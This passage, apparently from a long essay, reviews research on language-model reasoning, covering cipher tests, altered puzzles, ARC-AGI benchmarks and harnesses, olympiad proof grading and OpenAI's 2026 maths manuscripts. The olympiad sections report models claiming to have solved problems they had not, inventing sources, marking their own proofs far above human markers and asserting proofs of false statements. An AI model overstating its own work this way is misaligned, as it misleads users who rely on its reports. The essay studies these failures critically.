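The first factor measures how well the output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is in general. In a cipher, only one message fits, so the first factor should be zero for all others and the second should make no difference. But a network learns the first factor only approximately, so it gives several messages some probability. Suppose the correct message fits ten times better than a wrong one, but the wrong one is a hundred times more common in ordinary text. The product is then ten times higher for the wrong message. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model should behave as if it multiplied these factors, not that it literally does so.

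"Embers of Autoregression" tested whether GPT-4 does worse when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text. The test used a cipher called rot-13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. One set had 100 ordinary sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" A second set replaced some of the words with unlikely ones ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), and a third shuffled the second set's words. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. Its mistakes often turned odd text into more natural text, as when it decoded "Annathon writes to our Copyright Users" as "Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users".

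The effect appeared in other tasks too. GPT-4 reversed the order of a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it was not. McCoy and colleagues also predicted that a model would do worse at rare tasks than at equally complex common ones. GPT-4 was much more accurate at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

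These results do not depend on finding the best prompt, because McCoy and colleagues argue that "X is harder than Y", not that models cannot do X. They mostly used a plain request without a chain of thought, which is enough for a comparison as long as the testers treat both sets of sentences alike. Another prompt may still change the result, particularly one that brings both scores close to 100%.

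A year later, the same team tested whether training for reasoning had removed the effect (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*). On the cipher, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. It decoded the least probable sentences about as well as GPT-4 had decoded ordinary ones, but the accuracy gap between the least and most probable sentences was no smaller than before.

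o1-preview improved much more on rare tasks. It did about equally well on the common and rare versions of all five tasks, including the two conversions. Many of these scores were near 100%, which could have hidden a remaining difference, so the team made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1-preview sorted the list more accurately in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also did worse with a shift of 12 letters than with the common shift of 13, except when the hidden sentence was likely.

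The length of o1-preview's hidden reasoning provided another measure of difficulty. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. Researchers could use the same measure on newer models that get all the answers right. A model that can run code can avoid the problem in ciphers, as McCoy and colleagues suggest, because a short program decodes likely and unlikely sentences equally well.

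### Puzzles made easy

A model that relies on remembered solutions could do worse on a famous puzzle after the puzzle is made easier. Malek and colleagues made 97 well-known puzzles trivial by changing as few words or numbers as possible in each.

In one of the original problems, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The question is whether they can all end up the same colour, and they can't. Each meeting adds two to one colour and takes one from each of the others, so the difference between any two colours either stays the same or changes by three. For all the chameleons to match, two colours would have to reach zero together, so their difference would have to start as a multiple of three. The differences here are 2, 2 and 4, and none of these is a multiple of three. The altered puzzle has 15 purple,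 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon.

For 64 of the puzzles, the team also made a version of the trivial puzzle in a new setting, such as football fans who change clubs when they meet. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Original, 97 puzzles | Trivial, 97 puzzles | Original, 64 puzzles | Trivial, 64 puzzles | Trivial in a new setting, 64 puzzles |
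|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

On the full set, every model did worse on the trivial puzzles than on the originals. Four human markers also checked the solutions for material from the original puzzles. They found some in 38 of o1's 97 solutions, and 22 of those were wrong answers that followed the original solution almost exactly. On the chameleon puzzle, o1 reached the correct answer by adapting an argument about remainders from the original, and never mentioned that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair off.

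Every model did better when the problems had a new setting, which supports the view that the old wording had triggered the old solution. But o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the first drafts of the new versions, and text written by a language model may be easier for language models to follow, which could also explain the improvement.

The evidence is mixed for o3, the newest OpenAI model in the study, which lost 13 points on the full set but gained two on the 64 puzzles. The results of the two experiments are also hard to reconcile. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about six of the 97 originals wrong in one experiment and about 18 of 64 in the other, although the 64 come from the same collection. Either the models gave different answers or the marking must have differed. Human markers judged the full set, while the 64 have short answers that a program can check. It is therefore uncertain whether o3 has much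 of the weakness that GPT-4o clearly has.

Malek and colleagues conclude that language models "mimic training data rather than performing true reasoning". The results for the new settings count against such a broad claim, because o3 solved 80% of those puzzles and could not have done so by repeating the solutions to the famous originals.

### Lower accuracy and the absence of reasoning

Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal, and contrast it with matching patterns from the training data. They allow that a model may match abstract steps as well as words. A model that only matched familiar wording would fail most newly generated questions, but o1-preview correctly answered 77% of those that included a misleading statement. Matching abstract steps is hard to distinguish from reasoning in a test, because a model that recognises when to subtract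 in a story it has never seen is already doing part of what the definition requires.

If a model lacked an ability altogether, its scores should stay near guessing on every version of a task, whatever the prompt and however much working it writes out. Only the weaker models came close to this on the Alice question. Nezhurina and colleagues put "complete reasoning breakdown" in their title, but they write that reasoning is "not entirely absent" in the larger models, and they found mostly correct reasoning behind GPT-4's correct answers. They conclude that the ability exists but is fragile, which fits their results much better than the title does.

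A fragile ability can still be a serious problem for users. A model that is right 65% of the time on average may be always right on some versions of a question and always wrong on others. Someone who tries two or three examples before relying on it could easily see only the successes.

None of these four groups tested a model newer than o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from early 2025, so their scores don't show how the models of 2026 would do on the same questions. Results from planning tests suggest that unfamiliar wording now matters less, since random names reduced the number of tasks solved by a much smaller share for Gemini 3.1 Pro than for DeepSeek-R1. But the car wash question, which resembles an ordinary choice between walking and driving, shows that the problem had not disappeared by early 2026, at least for models that answered without much reasoning.

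The GSM-Symbolic templates and the Alice question have been public since 2024, so repeating those tests on current models would not settle the matter. A new test would need new templates as well as new numbers. It should also give the same questions to people, to measure how much a misleading sentence or a change of numbers affects them.

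## The ARC grid puzzles

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a test that tries to make remembered answers useless. Each task in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, has its own rule. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers how each input becomes its output, and applies the same rule to a new input. Here is a small invented example, in which 0 stands for an empty cell and every other digit for a colour:

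```
Pair 1             Pair 2             New input
2 0 0    2 0 0     0 0 0    0 0 1     0 0 0
0 0 0 →  2 0 0     0 0 1 →  0 0 1     0 0 0 →  ?
0 0 0    2 0 0     0 0 0    0 0 1     0 3 0
```

The first pair fits the rule "fill the left column", but the second doesn't. The simplest rule that fits both is that a coloured cell fills its own column, so the answer has 3s down the middle. Real tasks use up to ten colours and grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. People take about 30 seconds per task on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the newest version of the test.

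### What Chollet predicted

Chollet's 2019 paper proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, instead of by the skills it already has. The paper predated GPT-3, and Chollet applied its argument to language models later. He made that case at length in June 2024, when he and Mike Knoop, co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched ARC Prize, a competition with more than $1 million in prizes. The best score on the puzzles at the time was 34%.

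On launch day, Chollet gave an interview to Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. He described a language model as a large store of small programs, or methods of solution. Given a problem, the model retrieves a method that fits and runs it on the new values. Chollet was willing to call this reasoning in a weak sense, but he thought models could not assemble a new program when no stored one fit, which ARC tasks require them to do. The rules of these tasks are simple enough for young children, so a model that could write even simple new programs ought to find them.

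Chollet's forecasts were more careful than his theory. When Patel asked about a large language model (LLM) reaching 80% within a year, Chollet was "pretty skeptical" but did not rule it out. If one did so without training on material meant to anticipate the test, he said, the field would "quite possibly" be on track for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which ARC Prize defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently. ARC Prize (2024) was blunter in its launch announcement, which said "More scale will not enable LLMs to learn new skills" and called for new architectures or algorithms that let a system learn during the test.

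Chollet thought that a trained neural network is a curve fitted to data and generalises only to cases near that data. He expected a hybrid system to succeed, in which an outer program searches through combinations of symbolic operations and neural networks suggest where to look. Patel said friends of his expected a simpler method to work within a couple of years, which was to use reinforcement learning to favour chains of reasoning that end in correct answers. Chollet called this an empirical question, but his intuition was that it was "the very hard and unobvious part".

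### From zero to 87.5%

GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% with a plain prompt in 2024. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt reached 43% with GPT-4o that year, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). He had the model write 2,048 programs for each task and ran them on the example pairs to check them. In the example above, a program that fills the left column would fail on the second pair. As with the seating plans, making many attempts and checking them automatically can solve a task even if the model seldom gets a single attempt right.

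This result overturns the claim that GPT-4o can solve only a few percent of ARC tasks, and it does so under conditions Chollet accepted, since he had told Patel that adding a code interpreter was legitimate. It also counts against the idea that GPT-4o could only fetch finished programs, though a sceptic can credit most of the result to the search, roughly as ARC Prize did. Accuracy rose by only a constant amount each time the number of programs grew by the same factor, and brute-force search without any AI can solve at least half the tasks.

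In September 2024, o1-preview scored 18%, only slightly higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 14% and was not a reasoning model. ARC Prize concluded that o1 was "not a departure from the broader paradigm of fitting a curve".

Three months later Chollet reported a much larger jump in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). On 100 non-public tasks, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% with six samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024. The post now lists costs of $26 and $4,560 per task, compared with about $5 to pay a person. These figures depend heavily on the assumed price of a token. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, quoted the original cost of the six-sample run on 400 public tasks as $6,677, but the post now lists $66,772 for the same run.

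OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75% of ARC's public training tasks, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version.

### A harder set, and doubts about both

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It keeps the grids but combines several rules in one task, and people need about 300 seconds for each task. Chollet had thought o3 might score under 30% on it, even with a lot of computing power. The released o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 92.5%.

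It is uncertain how much of this rise reflects adaptation to new tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that developers have trained their models, deliberately or not, on so many similar tasks that the models hardly need to adapt. A developer could have a model invent ARC-like tasks, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. As evidence, the paper quotes reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which called colour 3 green and colour 6 magenta. Those are ARC's colours, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colour code. The quotation shows that Gemini's training included ARC material, but not that Google used millions of practice tasks, because the public ARC tasks have been online for years.

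Chollet raised this objection before the scores rose. He told Patel in 2024 that brute-force training on similar tasks could beat the test, and that this would be cheating. But the objection also makes it harder to say which high score he would have to accept.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, gets no instructions, and has to discover both the controls and the goal. If people need h actions for a level and the model needs a, the model scores (h/a)² for that level, up to a cap slightly above 100%. A model that completes a level in twice as many actions as people scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more in the total score.

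According to the April 2026 revision of the paper, the best score at release was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The paper contrasts such scores with the performance of people, who "can solve 100%" of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

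OpenAI complained mainly about the official harness software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see recent moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize soon found an even larger effect in its own tests.

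In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 55 non-public games with two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. These are the scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

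| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but when the settings match, the gap is still 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. From low effort upwards, more reasoning greatly improved the Standard score but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. Astra's lower scores on the Standard harness therefore seem to have come mostly from losing what it had worked out. The best run with the Provider Adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 on the Standard harness.

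Press reports often failed to distinguish the two conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still a very large improvement. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that critics warned Astra's record scores relied on "heavy prompt optimization". ARC Prize instead describes a change in what the model retains between moves.

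ARC Prize had good reason to distrust harnesses. A harness built by outside researchers raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. The researchers had built in strategies that did not carry over. That objection does not apply to keeping a model's reasoning, because it gives the model no information about the games. ARC Prize now reports both scores, and still thinks a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness.

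On the Standard harness, Astra cannot play these games as efficiently as people, but with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, the same network needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. A claim that a model cannot do something is therefore neither true nor false without a named harness. Claims of success also need one. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, writes that the model is "effectively reaching human parity" but does not mention the harness. The scores below 1% at release also came from one harness, though it probably does not explain all of the failure, since GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, reached only 38.3% on the easier public games even with its reasoning kept.

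### Chollet's account of what changed

In December 2024 Chollet treated o3 as confirmation that progress needed new ideas, not as a refutation. He argued that more computing for GPT-4 would not have produced o3's result. Earlier models, he wrote, could not recombine what they knew into a new program, and "the o series of models fixes that". He speculated that o3 searches through possible chains of thought as if they were programs, presumably with another model judging them. He named two differences from the hybrid he had wanted. The programs are in ordinary language, so the system cannot run them to see whether they work, and o3 relied on human-written examples of reasoning instead of learning to search by itself.

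The part of Chollet's claim about scale fits this account well. Over four years, larger models had raised the score from zero to 5%, and o3 combined a new kind of training with far more computing per answer. Chollet had also praised a small language model by Jack Cole that kept training during the test, separately for each task. He told Patel that ordinary language models lacked exactly this ability. So he had already allowed that a language model might do well on ARC if it could adapt during the test.

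Chollet's views on how this would happen fit less well. OpenAI's system is closer to the reinforcement learning that Patel's friends expected than to Chollet's hybrid, and the part he thought very hard produced results within six months. He had said that a fitted curve is intrinsically limited to local generalisation, and he made no exception for a curve trained to write long chains of thought. It is also awkward that ARC Prize saw o1 as more curve fitting in September, but Chollet included it in December in the series that had fixed the problem. OpenAI had revealed little about how o1 or o3 worked, so the new verdict rested mostly on o3's score.

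ARC Prize's *3-Month Update* (2024) says that the competition began with the hypothesis that AGI needs new ideas, and offered the prize money for proving it wrong. Only a larger model of the existing kind could have done that, because any other winning method would count as a new idea. Kambhampati's group protected its claim about planning in much the same way by putting o1 in a separate class.

The ARC Prize Foundation still defends a narrow version of the claim. *ARC-AGI-3* says that language models without reasoning at test time do poorly even on ARC-AGI-1, though it gives no scores for them. Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none", but this does not settle the question because the Provider Adapter still let it build on earlier turns. The paper also said that the latest reasoning models "show limited ability to cover novel domains", a claim that looked much weaker within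 five months. The designers had tried to make the private games unlike both the public ones and existing video games, though a developer could still train on large numbers of its own imitations. Chollet had told Patel that he would change his mind if he saw many cases of a model adapting on the fly to tasks new to it, and Astra's result comes close to that.

ARC Prize accepts that Astra can work out how an unfamiliar game behaves and win it without instructions. It also no longer expects people to keep needing far fewer actions than machines. It does not call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. This is consistent with Chollet's statement in 2024 that he expected a genuine solution to ARC to be a huge milestone but not necessarily AGI.

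## Olympiad proofs in 2025 and 2026

A program can check the answer to an ARC task or a school word problem. A proof has to hold at every step, so marking one usually takes an expert, and a solution that reaches the right result may earn almost no points. By early 2025 the best reasoning models matched top human competitors in the AIME, an American school contest that asks only for numerical answers. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models could also write proofs, using the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a harder contest for which students qualify through the AIME.

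One of the problems amounts to finding every k for which the kth powers of the numbers in row n of Pascal's triangle add up to a multiple of n + 1, for every n. Row 2 is 1, 2, 1, so its total is 2 + 2^k, which is divisible by 3 only if k is even. Checking a few more rows suggests that every even k works. This is correct, but most of the difficulty lies in proving it for all rows, so a marker who looked only at the final answer would accept a guess made without a proof.

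### The first results

The group, from ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, began testing within hours of the problems' release, so the models could hardly have trained on them. Each model attempted each problem four times, with one prompt that asked for a complete proof. All four graders had been on national olympiad teams or reached the last stage of selection for one. The USAMO does not publish a marking scheme, so the group wrote its own, with seven points per problem. Two graders marked each solution without knowing which model had produced it.

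The first version of the paper, dated 27 March 2025, covered six models: o1-pro, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, QwQ and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. DeepSeek-R1 did best, with an average of 2.0 points out of 42, or just under 5%. No solution got full marks.

Graders also recorded the first mistake in each solution, and flawed logic was the most common kind. Models often generalized a pattern from small cases to all cases without proving it. o3-mini tended to skip essential steps by calling them "trivial". On the Pascal's triangle problem, QwQ worked out that all even numbers qualify but then gave 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a single boxed answer. Every model consistently claimed to have solved the problems, whereas human contestants usually know when they have not.

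The models often repeated the same wrong approach in all four attempts at a problem. Each model's 24 attempts are therefore much weaker evidence of its ability on other olympiad problems than attempts at 24 different problems would be.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the abstract

Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, two days before the paper appeared. The group tested it within days and revised the paper in April. Gemini averaged 10.1 points, about 24%, which was roughly five times the best earlier score. Nearly all its points came from two problems, and it invented sources in all four attempts at the last problem. This time the graders partly knew which model they were grading, but that could hardly explain such a large difference.

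The revised abstract reports Gemini's score and still concludes that "current LLMs are inadequate for rigorous mathematical reasoning tasks". The body of the paper more accurately limits the claim to "rigorous olympiad-level mathematical reasoning". Most proofs that students and engineers need are far easier than the USAMO's, and the group did not test any of these easier proofs.

Another weakness in the paper's contrast between numerical answers and proofs is that the USAMO differs from the AIME in difficulty as well as in marking. A low USAMO score might therefore mean that a model could not find a solution, rather than that it could not write one rigorously. Having experts mark the full working on AIME problems would have separated these two explanations. The models repeatedly presented wrong proofs as right ones, which is fairly called a bluff, but the results do not show that their correct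 AIME answers were a bluff too.

An expanded version from around mid-June 2025 covered eleven models, the best of which scored about 30%. It limited its conclusion to "the level required by olympiad competitions" but said that closing the gap would take "substantial advances", and the next results came a month later.

### Two gold-medal claims in July 2025

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported solving five of the six problems. That is worth 35 of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal.

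The IMO's organisers graded Google DeepMind's solutions. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* quotes their president, Gregor Dolinar, who said in Google's announcement that the graders found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". OpenAI reported its own score. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI announced it right after the closing ceremony, while Google DeepMind waited until the following Monday. OpenAI said its experimental model worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet.

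It is uncertain how much of this ability was new. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that models already had most of what they needed in March, when its author wrote that o3-mini seemed to have much of the raw material for solving several USAMO problems. By May, Google's Deep Think system had solved one of the harder ones.

Gemini 2.5 Pro itself also did much better with help. Neurohive's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Achieved Gold Medal Performance at IMO 2025* describes a procedure in which the model writes a solution, a verifier looks for errors and gaps in the justification, and the system accepts the solution only after it passes five checks. With this procedure Gemini reportedly solved five of the six IMO problems, though not as an official entry. The problems were different from the USAMO's, so the scores are not directly comparable. But if the report is right, Gemini could do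 more than it did with the prompt used in March and April.

### The contests of 2026

Petrov's co-authors have kept testing newer models since the 2025 results. They run MathArena, a public website that tests new models on recent contests, and *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes what it had found by May 2026. The paper reports that the best model released before the 2025 USAMO scored just below 5% on it. This wording makes clear which models the old result covers, which the 2025 abstract did not.

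| Contest | System | Score | Who marked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO, March 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, best of the first six | just under 5% | graders chosen by Petrov's group |
| USAMO, March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 24% | the same graders |
| IMO, July 2025 | Google DeepMind's Deep Think | 35 of 42 | the organisers |
| IMO, July 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 of 42 | OpenAI's own claim |
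| Putnam, December 2025 | DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale in a special harness | 86% | the contest's official jury |
| USAMO, March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | a jury of models, then people |
| IMO, July 2026 | Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 of 42 each | the organisers, by the companies' account |
| IMO, July 2026 | four other systems | 42 of 42 each | software agents based on Claude |

The DeepSeek system's score on the Putnam, a contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, would have put it among the top three contestants. The jury knew that a model had written the solutions.

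GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USAMO, higher than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI released it in April, after the problems had become public. Among other leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47.0%. If the claim that language models are inadequate for olympiad proofs covers later models, GPT-5.4's result overturns it, but the result does not show that every current model can write such proofs.

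The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports the two perfect IMO scores based on the companies' statements. The companies received the problems after the human contestants had finished and had to submit solutions within a time limit. Seven of the 666 contestants also got full marks. The other four perfect scores come from tests that Deedy Das, an investor, ran himself on systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. *Premieră mondială* (2026), in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul, reports that only the two Chinese companies went through the official process, a difference that much of the press missed.

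In MathArena's data, models sometimes gave their own proofs higher marks than people did. In 2025 o3-mini gave its own USAMO solutions an average of 19.5 points, while human markers gave them 0.9. In 2026 GPT-5.4's marks for three models were within a percentage point of the human ones, but Claude Opus 4.6 gave its own proofs 58.9%, compared with 47.0% from human markers. Das may have used a better version of Claude, and the four systems may well deserve their scores, but without human marking those scores are weaker evidence than the official ones.

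One finding from March 2025 held up better than the scores. MathArena alters statements from the abstracts of new research papers to make them false, then asks models to prove them. A model passes if it says that the statement is false or that it cannot prove it. GPT-5.5 passed 71.7% of the time, GPT-5.4 37.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 4.5%. The model that wrote nearly perfect olympiad proofs in March 2026 still claimed to prove most of the false statements. The prompt encourages this by asking for a proof, but a mathematician with a mistaken conjecture would ask in the same way.

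### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI moved from contest problems to open research questions on a large scale. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results from an unreleased model, and OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and claims full solutions for 63% of the groups and special cases for another 27%. If those claims hold, the full solutions cover about 6% of the problems posed.

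About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In May, the best model on MathArena's research-level Lean test had proved only 17% of 41 statements. The comparison is rough, because models had a modest budget on that test and OpenAI has not said what its formal proofs cost, but it suggests that another reported weakness was shrinking within months.

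Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. In the Pascal's triangle problem, for example, someone might write the formal statement as "the total divided by n + 1 is a whole number". Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so the result is always a whole number, and the statement would be true for every k, odd or even. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements match the original problems.

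A related mismatch had already appeared in OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

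The manuscripts without a Lean proof depend on human checking. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A company representative said that about half of the results had gone out without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

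Independent mathematicians had confirmed little of this by late November. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), dated 29 November, reports expectations and first impressions, not completed checks. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Poor writing slows the checking. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

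The conditions under which the model produced these results are also uncertain. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model did not solve. Without that list, outsiders cannot tell which kinds of problem it still fails to solve.

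On 26 October OpenAI announced three further results and released the proofs of two for experts to examine. One of these is a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. The third proof concerns Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, and is 1,147 pages long. A committee of five physicists is keeping it private until they are convinced it is correct.

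## The Apple puzzle paper of June 2025 and the objections to it

Between the olympiad tests of spring 2025 and the gold-medal claims of July, a team at Apple tested how large a puzzle reasoning models could solve. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) reported an accuracy collapse, meaning that accuracy fell to near zero once a puzzle passed a certain size. Four of the six authors had also worked on GSM-Symbolic.

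The team distrusted maths contests as tests of reasoning. People scored higher on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, but models scored lower, possibly because they had seen the 2024 questions in training. The difficulty of a contest problem is also fixed, while a tester can make a puzzle harder by adding pieces one at a time.

### Four puzzles of adjustable size

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks stands on one of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the third peg, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. The number of moves is M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which equals 2ⁿ − 1, so three disks take seven moves and ten take 1,023.

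In Checker Jumping, n red checkers and n blue ones face each other across an empty space and have to swap sides. A checker can slide forward into the space or jump forward over one checker of the other colour. With one of each, red slides, blue jumps and red slides again. With n of each, the solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.

In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents all have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat held two people for groups of two or three pairs, and three people for larger groups. The remaining puzzle was a version of Blocks World in which the player has to interleave the blocks from two stacks into one.

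The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same underlying network but no training for long reasoning. It chose these models because their chains of thought are visible. It also measured the accuracy of o3-mini and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. The team analysed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer and gave the models no tools. A program accepted any list of moves that reached the goal, as long as every move was legal.

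### The collapse

On small puzzles, models without reasoning did as well as or better than the reasoning models, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds scored zero, even when the team allowed several attempts and compared models at equal numbers of tokens.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus reads the paper's charts as showing that Claude solved less than 80% of the puzzles with seven disks and almost none with eight. The number of moves does not predict failure across puzzles, since Claude was nearly perfect with five disks (31 moves) but failed at River Crossing with three pairs (11 moves).

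The reasoning models' chains of thought grew with the size of the puzzle up to a point, then shrank near the collapse, although they were well below the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues also examined the candidate solutions in Claude's chains. With one to three disks, Claude often found the right answer early and then kept trying wrong ones. With four to seven, its candidates improved slightly as it went on. With eight or more, almost none was right at any point.

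In another experiment, the team added the recursive method for Hanoi to the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy collapsed at roughly the same puzzle size as before. The team found this surprising, since finding a method should take much more computation than executing one. The result is less surprising if the models already knew the method, which is a standard exercise in programming courses. In that case, the experiment shows that the models had trouble executing the method rather than finding it.

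Shojaee and colleagues drew much broader conclusions, writing that current approaches may be encountering "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning" and that the fall in thinking tokens suggests "an inherent compute scaling limit" in reasoning models. But they had tested a handful of models from early 2025 on four puzzles, which they describe as "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks". In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps, which suggests that the limit could at least be raised.

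### River crossings without a solution

River Crossing with a three-person boat can be solved for up to five pairs, but not for six or more. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment dated 10 June, pointed out that the first version of the Apple paper included the larger groups anyway and counted every answer for them as a failure. The impossibility was a published result, and the team could also have checked it directly. With six pairs, each of the 12 people and the boat can be on either of two banks, so there are at most 2¹³ = 8,192 situations, which a computer can search in less than a second.

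Lawsen adds that models scored zero "for correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but gives no example of a model recognising one. Such cases were probably uncommon. The Apple team analysed only answers that listed moves in the requested format, so a reply that only called the puzzle impossible should have been excluded before scoring. And when Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview unsolvable Blocksworld problems in 2024, it recognised only 27% of them as unsolvable.

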